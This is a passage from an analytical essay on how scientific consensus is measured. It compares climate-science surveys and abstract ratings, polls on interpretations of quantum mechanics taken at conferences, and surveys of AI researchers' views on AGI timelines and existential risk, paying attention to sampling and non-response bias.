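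In 2012, researchers at PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, and their partners contacted about 6,550 people for a survey, most of whom had written papers on global warming, its effects or ways to limit it (PBL, 2015). They included about 200 people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, so that the main criticisms would be represented. These critics made up almost 5% of the 1,868 respondents, and about half of them had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals. Verheggen acknowledges in *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* that including them somewhat magnifies dissent. He puts agreement that greenhouse gases were the largest cause of recent warming, or tied for largest, at about 85%.

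That percentage leaves out people who answered "unknown", "I don't know" or "other". On a related question, whether greenhouse gases from human activity had caused more than half of the warming since the mid-20th century, 84% of the 1,461 respondents who took a position said yes. Those who said yes make up 66% of all 1,868 respondents. Both percentages are correct, but the higher one measures the balance of opinion only among those willing to judge the statement.

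### Rating abstracts

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, read abstracts instead of sending out questionnaires. In 2004 she reported that none of the 928 abstracts matching the search phrase "global climate change" disputed the consensus. John Cook and a team of volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, extended the method to 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Two raters judged each abstract without seeing who had written it or where it had appeared.

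| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all 11,944 | Share of the 4,014 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Calls the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

About a third of the abstracts endorse human causation, and they outnumber those that reject it by fifty to one, so it is wrong to say that 97% of climate papers endorse it. It would be just as wrong to conclude that two thirds of the authors are undecided. A researcher writing an abstract about measuring ice thickness by radar has no reason to mention what is warming the planet, just as a seismologist writing about an earthquake has no reason to argue that continents move.

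Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors to test how to interpret abstracts that took no position, and 1,189 of them rated 2,142 of their own papers based on the full text. They classed 53.8% of the papers whose abstracts took no position as endorsing human causation. Across all 2,142 papers, endorsements rose from the raters' 791 to 1,342 and rejections from 12 to 39, so the raters had missed positions on both sides. Of the papers that authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation, although only 14% of the authors contacted had replied.

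The rules for rating abstracts affect the share that endorse the consensus far more than the ratio of endorsements to rejections. Oreskes estimated that 75% of her papers endorsed the consensus, assuming that work on the effects of climate change or on limiting it accepted the human cause. Cook's team applied stricter rules to a nearly identical set and found that 28% did, but neither found any rejections.

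Cook's definition of endorsement was still broad. An abstract counted if it recommended storing carbon in soil to limit climate change, since that advice presupposes that carbon dioxide causes warming. Critics pointed out that the team's data file listed only 64 abstracts, or 0.5%, as stating explicitly that humans cause most of the warming. This is a fair objection to presenting the 97% as thousands of separate findings about the cause, because many of the endorsing authors had accepted a conclusion that other people had tested. But the 64 doesn't measure agreement, because scientists seldom restate in an abstract what their readers already accept.

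The economist Richard Tol criticized the study in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He argued that the sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, that the data were of low quality, and that the team had mistaken a trend in the mix of papers for a trend in endorsement. For example, if journals publish more papers each year on cutting emissions, implicit endorsements can multiply without anyone changing their mind.

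Tol also calculated a somewhat lower level of consensus. In *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’*, published in the same journal, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) traced the lower figure to an error that had created about 300 nonexistent rejections. Adding 300 rejections to the 78 real ones would lower the consensus from 97% to about 90%. Cook and colleagues defended their original result, give or take one percentage point.

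The dispute was more about the quality of the count than the state of the field. Skeptical Science's *Richard Tol accidentally confirms the 97% global warming consensus*, written by Tol's opponents, quotes his own paper as saying that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human causation. Tol (2016), in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’*, added that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters. The raters, who accepted the consensus themselves, initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. Such problems could easily shift the 32.6% but are unlikely to have produced the 97%, because the authors' ratings of their own papers gave nearly the same result. Lynas (2021) later put agreement in the more recent literature above 99%.

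### Signatures without a denominator

A petition's signature count can't be converted into a percentage, because nobody knows how many people saw the petition and declined to sign, or never saw it.

More than 31,000 Americans with degrees in science or related fields signed the Oregon Petition, which a small private institute in Oregon began circulating in 1998. They denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from greenhouse gases. Well over ten million Americans hold such degrees, so the signatories are a fraction of 1% of them. This doesn't show that the rest disagreed with the petition, since most of them were probably never asked to sign it.

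The National Center for Science Education launched Project Steve in 2003 to make fun of lists of scientists who doubted evolution. Only scientists called Steve, Stephanie or a similar name may sign its statement supporting evolution, and more than 1,400 have done so. About 1% of Americans have such a name, and the name has nothing to do with a person's view of evolution, so each signer represents roughly a hundred scientists who would sign if they were eligible. But the project doesn't count the Steves who would refuse to sign.

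Sometimes even the number of signatories is unreliable. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that many of the 105 signatories of the Leipzig Declaration, a 1995 statement against the climate consensus, worked in unrelated fields, and that 12 denied signing it.

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, collected such lists from both sides, covering 1,372 researchers. The "unconvinced" had signed sceptical statements. The "convinced" had signed statements supporting action on climate change or had helped write the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The study ranked everyone by the number of their climate publications. According to Scientific American's *Experto Crede*, the unconvinced made up 2.5% of the top 200, which leaves 97.5% convinced.

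Because the team classified people by their signatures, it didn't have to judge anyone's views, and only three researchers fell into both groups. One of them, the mathematician Gordon Swaters, had withdrawn his name from a sceptical letter as soon as he discovered it there. The method is weaker for people who signed nothing. Of 619 contributors to the IPCC report, 117 had signed one of the supporting statements and one had signed a sceptical statement. The team counted the rest, roughly four in five, as convinced because they had put their names to the report. That is reasonable, but the low signing rate shows how few specialists sign public statements even when their opinion is hardly in doubt. Anderegg and colleagues note that some employers forbid signing and some scientists avoid it on principle.

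The same limits apply to a letter from the AI industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the founder of a watchdog group who saw "strong consensus" in the list.

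The list cannot establish a consensus among employees. Google and Meta together employ well over 100,000 people, so if everyone there was eligible to sign, at most about 1% did. If only senior researchers were eligible, the share could be many times higher. The letter shows that people at the top of rival companies were willing to make this request in public, which an anonymous survey could not have shown.

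People also sign statements for a purpose. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race. Both backed the same sentence about tools, and their signatures do not show how likely either thinks a catastrophe is. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

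### Why specialists agree more

In every study that compared groups by expertise, agreement rose with specialisation.

| Study | Broad group | Agreement | Specialised group | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 3,146 Earth scientists | 82% | 77 publishing climate specialists | 97.4% |
| Scientific American, on Anderegg's data | 908 researchers with at least 20 climate papers | 90% | 200 most published | 97.5% |
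| Verheggen | Respondents who took a position | about 85% | Those with more than 10 papers | 90% |
| LSU, Myers and colleagues | 2,548 Earth scientists | 91.1% | 153 confirmed climate experts | 98.7% |

Most writers on the subject take this gradient to mean that people who know more about the climate are more likely to accept that humans are warming it. But the same pattern would appear if people who already accepted the idea were more likely to enter climate science, get published and stay. In that case, the specialists' agreement would reflect recruitment more than the evidence.

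Choosing people by their opinions can produce almost any level of agreement. In 2016 Tol listed agreement figures from earlier studies that ranged from 7% to 100%. The 7% came from a group in the Dutch survey whom the researchers had invited because they were sceptics. It is an open question whether climate science also selects people by opinion, less visibly, by discouraging dissenters.

Some of this suspicion is that journals suppress sceptical papers. That matters particularly for Anderegg's study, because its 20-paper minimum removed about 80% of the unconvinced researchers. Stephen Schneider, a co-author who had edited a climate journal since the 1970s, told Scientific American that the critics had no data on how often journals rejected their submissions. He was right, but without such data nobody can rule out a bias.

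Anderegg and colleagues offered indirect evidence on whether journals had shut out equally qualified sceptics by looking at training, which journal editors don't control. If journals had done so, the sceptics' doctorates should resemble those of other climate researchers. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of publishing climate scientists. Nearly half of the rest of the sample worked in geology. Suppression is therefore a poor explanation for most of the difference in publications.

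People also choose what to study, so scientists' training could reflect opinions they already held. But few of these scientists are likely to have chosen their field because of their views on global warming, since the unconvinced received their PhDs in 1977 on average and the convinced in 1987, before it became a major political dispute. The unconvinced were also older on average, which might explain part of the disagreement independently of expertise.

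According to LSU, agreement rose between 2009 and 2019 from 47% to 84.1% among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, and from 64% to 91% among meteorologists. Recruitment into climate science would not explain a rise among people outside the field, but such a rise would be expected if specialists had simply absorbed the evidence first. The comparison is rough, because the 2009 figures are based on 103 economic geologists and 36 meteorologists, and the 2019 question was different. Younger colleagues may also have replaced some of the doubters, and others may have deferred to the climate scientists without examining the evidence.

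This evidence suggests that knowledge is the main cause of the gradient, though selection may add a few percentage points to agreement among the most expert scientists. Following the same scientists from graduate school onwards, and recording who changes their mind and who leaves the field, would give a better answer, but none of these studies did so. Much of the confidence that the specialists are right comes from the physics of greenhouse gases, which scientists understood long before anyone polled them.

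A similar gradient among AI researchers would need its own test, since people may go into AI safety because they already fear a catastrophe.

### One statement, thousands of scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and his colleagues designed a survey to measure consensus. Respondents rate their agreement with a single statement on a five-point scale, which takes about ten seconds. A coordinator at each participating institution emails the scientists there. The team therefore knows how many people it invited, and the invitation comes from a colleague instead of a stranger.

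In a 2023 trial, the team asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third of them, 6,807, responded. That response rate is only slightly higher than Doran and Zimmerman's, but the trial surveyed twice as many people and covered many fields. The institutions were ones with a willing coordinator, so they are not a random sample of the world's scientific institutions. The survey also asked about only one statement, so it couldn't show why someone disagreed. A scientist who was sure about the virus could still object to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

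Vickers and another group of colleagues published a survey on extraterrestrial life in 2025. Of 521 astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed that at least a basic kind of life probably exists elsewhere in the universe. Fewer than 2% disagreed, and about 12% chose the neutral option. Excluding the neutral answers raises agreement to about 98%, which would be similar to the level of agreement on human-caused warming.

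The 87% figure, which includes the neutral astrobiologists, is the better summary, although this is open to dispute. One can argue that a neutral respondent has no opinion to count, and Cook's team also set aside abstracts without a position. But those abstracts were mostly about something else, and many of their authors endorsed the consensus when asked. The neutral astrobiologists read the exact statement and chose not to agree with it. Nobody has yet found direct evidence on the question, so their neutrality may be a considered judgment.

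Agreement among scientists outside astrobiology was 88.4%, slightly higher than among the astrobiologists. The survey therefore shows no sign that specialist knowledge made much difference, or that the field attracts people who believe in alien life. Both groups may have relied on the same general argument, that the universe contains an enormous number of planets.

### When different methods agree

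The case for a climate consensus is stronger than any single study because the methods have different weaknesses. People who don't respond can skew a survey and raters can misread abstracts, but neither problem affects the other method. When several methods all find overwhelming agreement among publishing specialists, a flaw in just one of them can't explain the agreement.

The studies overlap. Cook worked on the count of abstracts, the Dutch survey and the 2019 survey, and the Dutch team took many of its names from the lists that Cook and Anderegg had used. All of the specialist figures also depend on who gets published. If journals excluded dissenters, every method would be affected in the same direction, so readers also need the evidence about training and change over time.

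Researchers cannot apply the same combination of methods to a question about the future. A climate abstract can report measurements of warming that has already happened, or build on other people's measurements, but no paper can report data on whether AI will cause human extinction. Counting papers that discuss the possibility would mostly show who found it worth writing about. Researchers would have to ask the other authors what they believe, because a paper on image recognition that never mentions extinction might come from someone who considers the idea absurd or from someone who worries about it every day.

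## Small polls of conference audiences, selected lists and volunteers

Scientists are easiest to poll when they are already gathered in one room. Speakers and organisers have handed out questionnaires at conferences for decades, and newspapers and websites now run similar polls online. The samples are usually small, but their size generally matters less than who is in them. Polls about quantum mechanics show this most clearly, because physicists at different meetings have filled in the same questionnaire.

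Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics, but not on what it implies about reality. In the Copenhagen interpretation, which many of them learn as students, a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of 1957, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. David Bohm proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. In information-based interpretations, the quantum state describes what an observer knows. These interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so experiments have not settled which is right.

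### One questionnaire, two conferences

In August 1997, the physicist Max Tegmark polled a workshop at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, on interpretations of quantum mechanics. The largest group, with 18 votes, was undecided or liked none of the options. Copenhagen received 13 votes, many worlds 8, Bohm 4 and other theories 5 (Tegmark 1997, *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*). Tegmark admitted that the poll was highly unscientific, since several people had voted more than once and many had abstained. He still saw a striking shift in opinion since the days when Copenhagen dominated, although he had no earlier poll to compare it with.

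Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger asked 16 multiple-choice questions at a conference that Zeilinger had organised in Traunkirchen, Austria, in July 2011 (*A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, 2013). Of the 33 people who handed in the form, 42% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, 24% an information-based interpretation and 18% many worlds, while nobody chose Bohm's theory. The three physicists warned that they could not claim that their poll represented the field, and that Bohm's theory might have got no votes because of who happened to attend. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) described all the participants as leading thinkers.

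Travis Norsen and Sarah Nelson gave the same questionnaire to people at a conference in Bielefeld, Germany, in April 2013, and 76 of the roughly 100 people there filled it in. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) reports that 63% chose Bohm's theory and 4% chose Copenhagen. At Bielefeld, 15% called quantum information a breath of fresh air for the foundations of physics, compared with 76% at Traunkirchen.

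The wording was identical and physicists did not abandon Copenhagen within 21 months, so these differences came from the organisers inviting different people. Several of the organisers at Bielefeld were prominent supporters of Bohm's theory, and their conference series promoted the ideas of John Bell, a physicist who thought highly of that theory. Zeilinger is a leading advocate of an updated Copenhagen view. Norsen and Nelson thought it generally reasonable for organisers to choose guests who suit a meeting's theme, but concluded that such polls reflect the guest lists more than the field.

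Norsen and Nelson also made fun of their own sample size. Schlosshauer and colleagues had called their poll the most comprehensive of its kind to date, and the Bielefeld poll was more than twice as large. Norsen and Nelson could therefore call Bohm's theory the most popular interpretation in the most comprehensive poll ever conducted, but they said this meant almost nothing.

About three quarters of the people at Bielefeld took part, so non-response was not the main problem. *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics* (Sommer 2013) got forms back from 18 of 21 participants at a meeting in the Black Forest. Large surveys almost never get response rates this high. But a high response rate only guarantees that the result describes the people who were asked, and these polls asked only conference guests.

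### Physicists outside the conference room

Later surveys reached more ordinary physicists. In 2016, Sivasundaram and Nielsen polled 149 physicists of all specialisms at eight universities. Of these, 39% chose Copenhagen, 6% chose many worlds and 36% had no preferred interpretation, according to *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025).

In 2025, the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and invited people attending a centenary meeting to take it too. Just over 1,100 people responded. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports that 36% chose Copenhagen, 15% many worlds and 7% Bohm's theory. That summer, 1,675 people answered an open online survey run by the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026)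 reports 35.7% for Copenhagen and 11% for many worlds.

| Respondents | Number | Copenhagen | Most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | Many worlds, 17% |
| Traunkirchen conference, 2011 | 33 | 42% | Information-based, 24% |
| Bielefeld conference, 2013 | 76 | 4% | Bohm, 63% |
| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | Information-based, about 7% |
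| Authors of recent quantum papers, 2025 | over 1,100 | 36% | Information-based, 17% |
| *Physics Magazine* survey, 2025 | 1,675 | 36% | Many worlds, 11% |

None of the last three surveys used a random sample of physicists. Only about 7% of the people *Nature* contacted replied, and anyone who came across the *Physics Magazine* survey could answer it. But the three surveys recruited people in different ways, and in each, between 35% and 39% of respondents favored the Copenhagen interpretation. That agreement is better evidence than the size of any one survey, although people who find the question tedious may have avoided all three.

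*Nature*'s data also show that a poll's result can depend heavily on which kinds of physicists answer it. Almost half of the experimentalists chose Copenhagen, compared with 33% of the theorists and 20% of those who had done research on philosophy or the foundations of quantum mechanics. A foundations conference draws on that last group, so a poll there would probably understate Copenhagen's support among physicists even if the organisers invited specialists at random. At Traunkirchen, 42% chose Copenhagen, about twice the share in that group, which again suggests that the choice of guests affected the result.

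Even the 36% overstates how many respondents shared a belief. Gibney reports that only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or useful. Those who chose Copenhagen also disagreed about the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state. Of them, 29% said that it represents something real, and 63% said that it is only information about probabilities.

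A conference poll can still be right. Afshordi and colleagues compared the results of the magazine's survey with those of 85 scientists polled at a 2024 meeting on black holes. In both groups, 68% took "big bang" to mean a hot, dense early state, not a beginning of time, and 18.8% thought that black holes destroy information. The groups disagreed about why two ways of measuring the universe's expansion give different results. At the conference, 35% blamed errors in the supernova data, compared with 16.7% in the magazine's survey. Someone who saw only the conference results couldn't have told which of them would hold up in a larger group.

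Comparing polls of such different groups can produce almost any trend. Tegmark saw a shift towards many worlds. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* suggests that information-based views may have gained ground since 2016, though it warns that the two surveys used different categories and methods. Jedlička and colleagues found stability over several decades, based partly on a Czech poll in which 30 people answered the question about interpretations. Norsen and Nelson pointed out that the conference polls, if read as a series, would imply that support for many worlds surged before 1997, stood still until 2011 and then collapsed.

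### The 58% who accept many worlds

Supporters of many worlds often claim that 58% of leading physicists accept it. The claim spread through a many-worlds FAQ that Michael Price put online in the 1990s. Price cited Frank Tipler's 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, and Tipler credited a poll by the political scientist L. David Raub of 72 leading cosmologists and other quantum field theorists. In that poll, 58% said many worlds was true, 18% rejected it, 13% were not yet convinced and 11% had no opinion.

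The percentages are at least arithmetically possible, since they match 42, 13, 9 and 8 people, which add up to 72. The supporters reportedly included Richard Feynman, who died in February 1988, so some of the answers must be older than that. But Raub does not seem to have published a report, and the accounts in circulation omit his list of names, how he chose them and how many refused to answer. So nobody can check whether the 72 were the leading people in their fields, or whether "yes" meant the same thing to all of them. Stephen Hawking and Murray Gell-Mann are said to have accepted the theory's content while objecting to its name.

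Cosmologists also have a special reason to like many worlds. They apply quantum mechanics to the whole universe, but the Copenhagen interpretation seems to require an observer outside the system being measured, and nobody can be outside the universe. Even if the 58% is accurate, it describes a group unusually interested in many worlds. Support in the three broader surveys was between 6% and 15%.

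People can make the same mistake without any poll. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote that most working physicists accept many worlds. Nielsen replied in *The interpretation of quantum mechanics* that it is easy to mistake the opinion of one's own community for that of physicists at large. He recalled that a supporter of many worlds had polled an audience of about 200 at a quantum computing conference in 1998. The theory did well but finished somewhat behind Copenhagen. Nielsen advised readers to be wary of this too, because his memory of the poll was almost six years old.

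### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Early polls about AI also took place at conferences. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College to celebrate 50 years of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The questions differed, and so did the audiences, because a conference on AGI attracts people who think it can be built.

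To avoid relying on a single audience, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at the University of Oxford, invited about 550 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That standard is easier to achieve than the HLMI in later ESPAI rounds, which has to beat human workers at every task.

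| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance that HLMI is bad or extremely bad | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
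| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The groups' estimates of when HLMI would have an even chance of existing were only ten years apart, but the groups disagreed far more about what would happen next. People at the AGI conferences gave a 24% chance of existential catastrophe, three times the figure given by the most cited authors.

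The combined result therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group replied. The AGI conferences supplied 20% of the people invited but 42% of the answers. If each group's respondents were representative of everyone invited from that group, weighting the groups by the number of invitations would lower the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from 31% to about 25%, and that of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. Neither weighting is right, because the four groups together do not make up a natural population. Readers told only that experts see a one in three chance of a bad outcome can't tell that the figure depends on this choice. More than two thirds of the answers came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they thought this had affected the response rates.

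Another weakness is that their median date for a 90% chance of HLMI, 2075, leaves out the 28 people, about one in six, who said the probability would never reach 90%. Counting their answers as later than any date would make the median later.

Some of the people most sceptical about AI may have ignored Müller and Bostrom's invitation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, wrote back that he "wouldn’t think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether sceptics were missing, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply. Three did, and the dates they gave were mostly earlier than the average for their groups. Müller and Bostrom said that this was far too few replies for a confident judgment, but that they had found no support for the worry. Their check was very unlikely to find any, because someone who objects to the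 survey will probably ignore a second email too.

### When and whether

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that much of this sample came from specialised conferences. In 2016 he polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whom the association elects for distinguished work, much as academies elect their members. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and 80 answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. *MIT Technology Review* published the results under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

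Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pointed out in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was among the best-known researchers warning about the danger. They added that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

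Etzioni's sample was better suited to finding out what distinguished AI researchers think, and his response rate of 41% was higher than the 29% among the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But his conclusion doesn't follow from his question, because a person who expects a danger in 40 years may want to start preparing now. Dafoe and Russell's reply is also limited, because it relies on Müller and Bostrom's sample, which Etzioni had good reason to distrust. Among the most cited authors in that sample, the mean chance given to a bad or extremely bad outcome was 21%, which suggests that some eminent researchers were worried, but only 29 of those authors had answered.

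The two polls largely agree about timing. In 2013, the median answers from the most cited authors were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Anyone with those views would have had to choose "more than 25 years" or "never" in Etzioni's poll. The headlines were opposite mostly because the pollsters asked about different things and drew different conclusions from the answers.

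In March 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a poll of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could think this and still expect another method to produce AGI within a few years. What counts as a "current approach" also becomes less clear as methods change. If developers add new training methods to a large language model, some researchers will call the result a scaled-up version of the old approach and others will call it a new one.

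A later poll asked a similar question and got a less lopsided answer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the technology site Cybernews found in October 2026 that 52.4% of AI researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. The polls differed in respondents, wording and answer options, so the difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have grown more confident in current methods.

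Some of the Cybernews answers are also hard to reconcile. More of the 103 respondents said that AGI already exists (22.3%) than said that current methods are sufficient to build it. At least three people must have given the first answer but not the second.

### The same question at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University about his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him on stage. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction-or-disempowerment question both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60% range. The median among AI researchers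 in the 2023 ESPAI round was 5%.

The obvious explanation is that people who spend an evening on a book with that title tend to be interested in the danger already. The audience was also not made up of AI researchers. Only 8 of the 89 people were faculty members or academic researchers, and 13 were retired.

The question had also changed. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe. They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The first was "under 5%", and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip". Unlike a blank space, a scale has a middle, which someone without a firm opinion may take as the normal answer.

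The effect of the audience is easier to see in another question, for which Kestin and Soares kept the original wording. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey, as had 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Advances in AI between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but most of it is more likely due to who came to the event.

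The before-and-after comparison is more informative because it follows the same people. Of the 35 who changed their estimate of the risk, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered it. Bias in who attended cannot produce such a change by itself, though it limits whom the finding applies to. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and no comparison group heard a different talk.

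### Almost 40%, or more than half

Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026 among 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% want slower development of the most advanced systems, while Sandle wrote that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Both statements fit these answers, because the first two groups add up to 54.9%.

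These percentages correspond to 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102, so one respondent apparently skipped the question. "More than half" means 56 people, and if six of them had answered differently, the share would have been less than half.

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when *p* is one half, which gives about 9.7 percentage points for *n* = 103. The true share in favour of slowing or halting could therefore be from about 45 to 65%. Even if Cybernews sampled AI researchers at random, the poll does not establish that most of them hold this view.

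The formula assumes that every AI researcher had the same chance of ending up in the sample, so that only luck could make it unrepresentative. But in an online poll, people choose whether to answer. Suppose that researchers who want a slowdown or halt were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. A poll result of 54.9% would then mean a true share of about 38%. If they were half as likely to take part, the true share would be about 71%. This range is wider than the margin of error, which adds further uncertainty.

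The sample was also geographically unusual, with 43.7% of respondents from Europe and 21.4% from North America, where several leading AI companies are based. Playtech notes that the poll does not represent a consensus of the scientific community, but its headline has no such warning.

A similar percentage from another poll does not necessarily confirm the result, because the two polls may have asked different questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. That is close to the 39.2% in the Cybernews poll, but a person can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible and still be satisfied with the current pace.

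### Finding opinions and reasons

A small poll can show that an opinion exists. The Bielefeld poll is weak evidence of how many physicists support Bohm's theory, but it shows that at least 48 people at a serious conference did. A reader of the Traunkirchen poll might have thought the theory had no supporters left. A biased guest list does not weaken this kind of conclusion, as long as the guests belong to the field.

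In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. Müller and Bostrom quote his summary of the answers about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These proportions aren't comparable with ESPAI's, but the poll shows that some AI researchers were worried about this risk long before the recent advances.

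Small polls can also show where experts disagree. One question at Traunkirchen and Bielefeld was about Bell's theorem, which concerns what any theory must give up to match certain experiments. At Traunkirchen, 52% took it to mean that measurements nobody performs have no results, compared with 3% at Bielefeld, where 74% chose some form of influence between distant objects. Norsen and Nelson found this more surprising than the split over interpretations, because the two groups disagreed about the assumptions of a mathematical theorem. The percentages describe only the guests, but they showed physicists which argument to examine more closely.

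Respondents' comments can serve the same purpose. At Bielefeld, people wrote "define quantum state" and "formulation too unclear" in the margins, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about words. Links between answers need more caution. Schlosshauer and colleagues looked for answers that tended to go together, including answers that only four people had given. With groups that small, one changed answer could create or remove a link.

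The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60 and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

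The three mathematicians are colleagues and may not have reached their estimates independently. Their answers would also raise the average considerably, and the average would leave out the third group, whose members gave no number. Omni's description of the three camps is therefore more informative than an average would have been.

A researcher who mainly wants to know people's reasons can interview them instead of using a questionnaire. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Each person in a group that small counts for four percentage points, so the proportions mean little. But an interviewer can ask what someone means by "automation", or what evidence would change their mind.

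## Who answers the large surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI individually invites every author it can reach from a fixed set of publication venues, so the organisers' acquaintances and interests don't decide who is invited. This avoids the guest-list problem of the quantum polls, which reached only conference attendees, but most people invited to take ESPAI never respond.

### Invitations and replies

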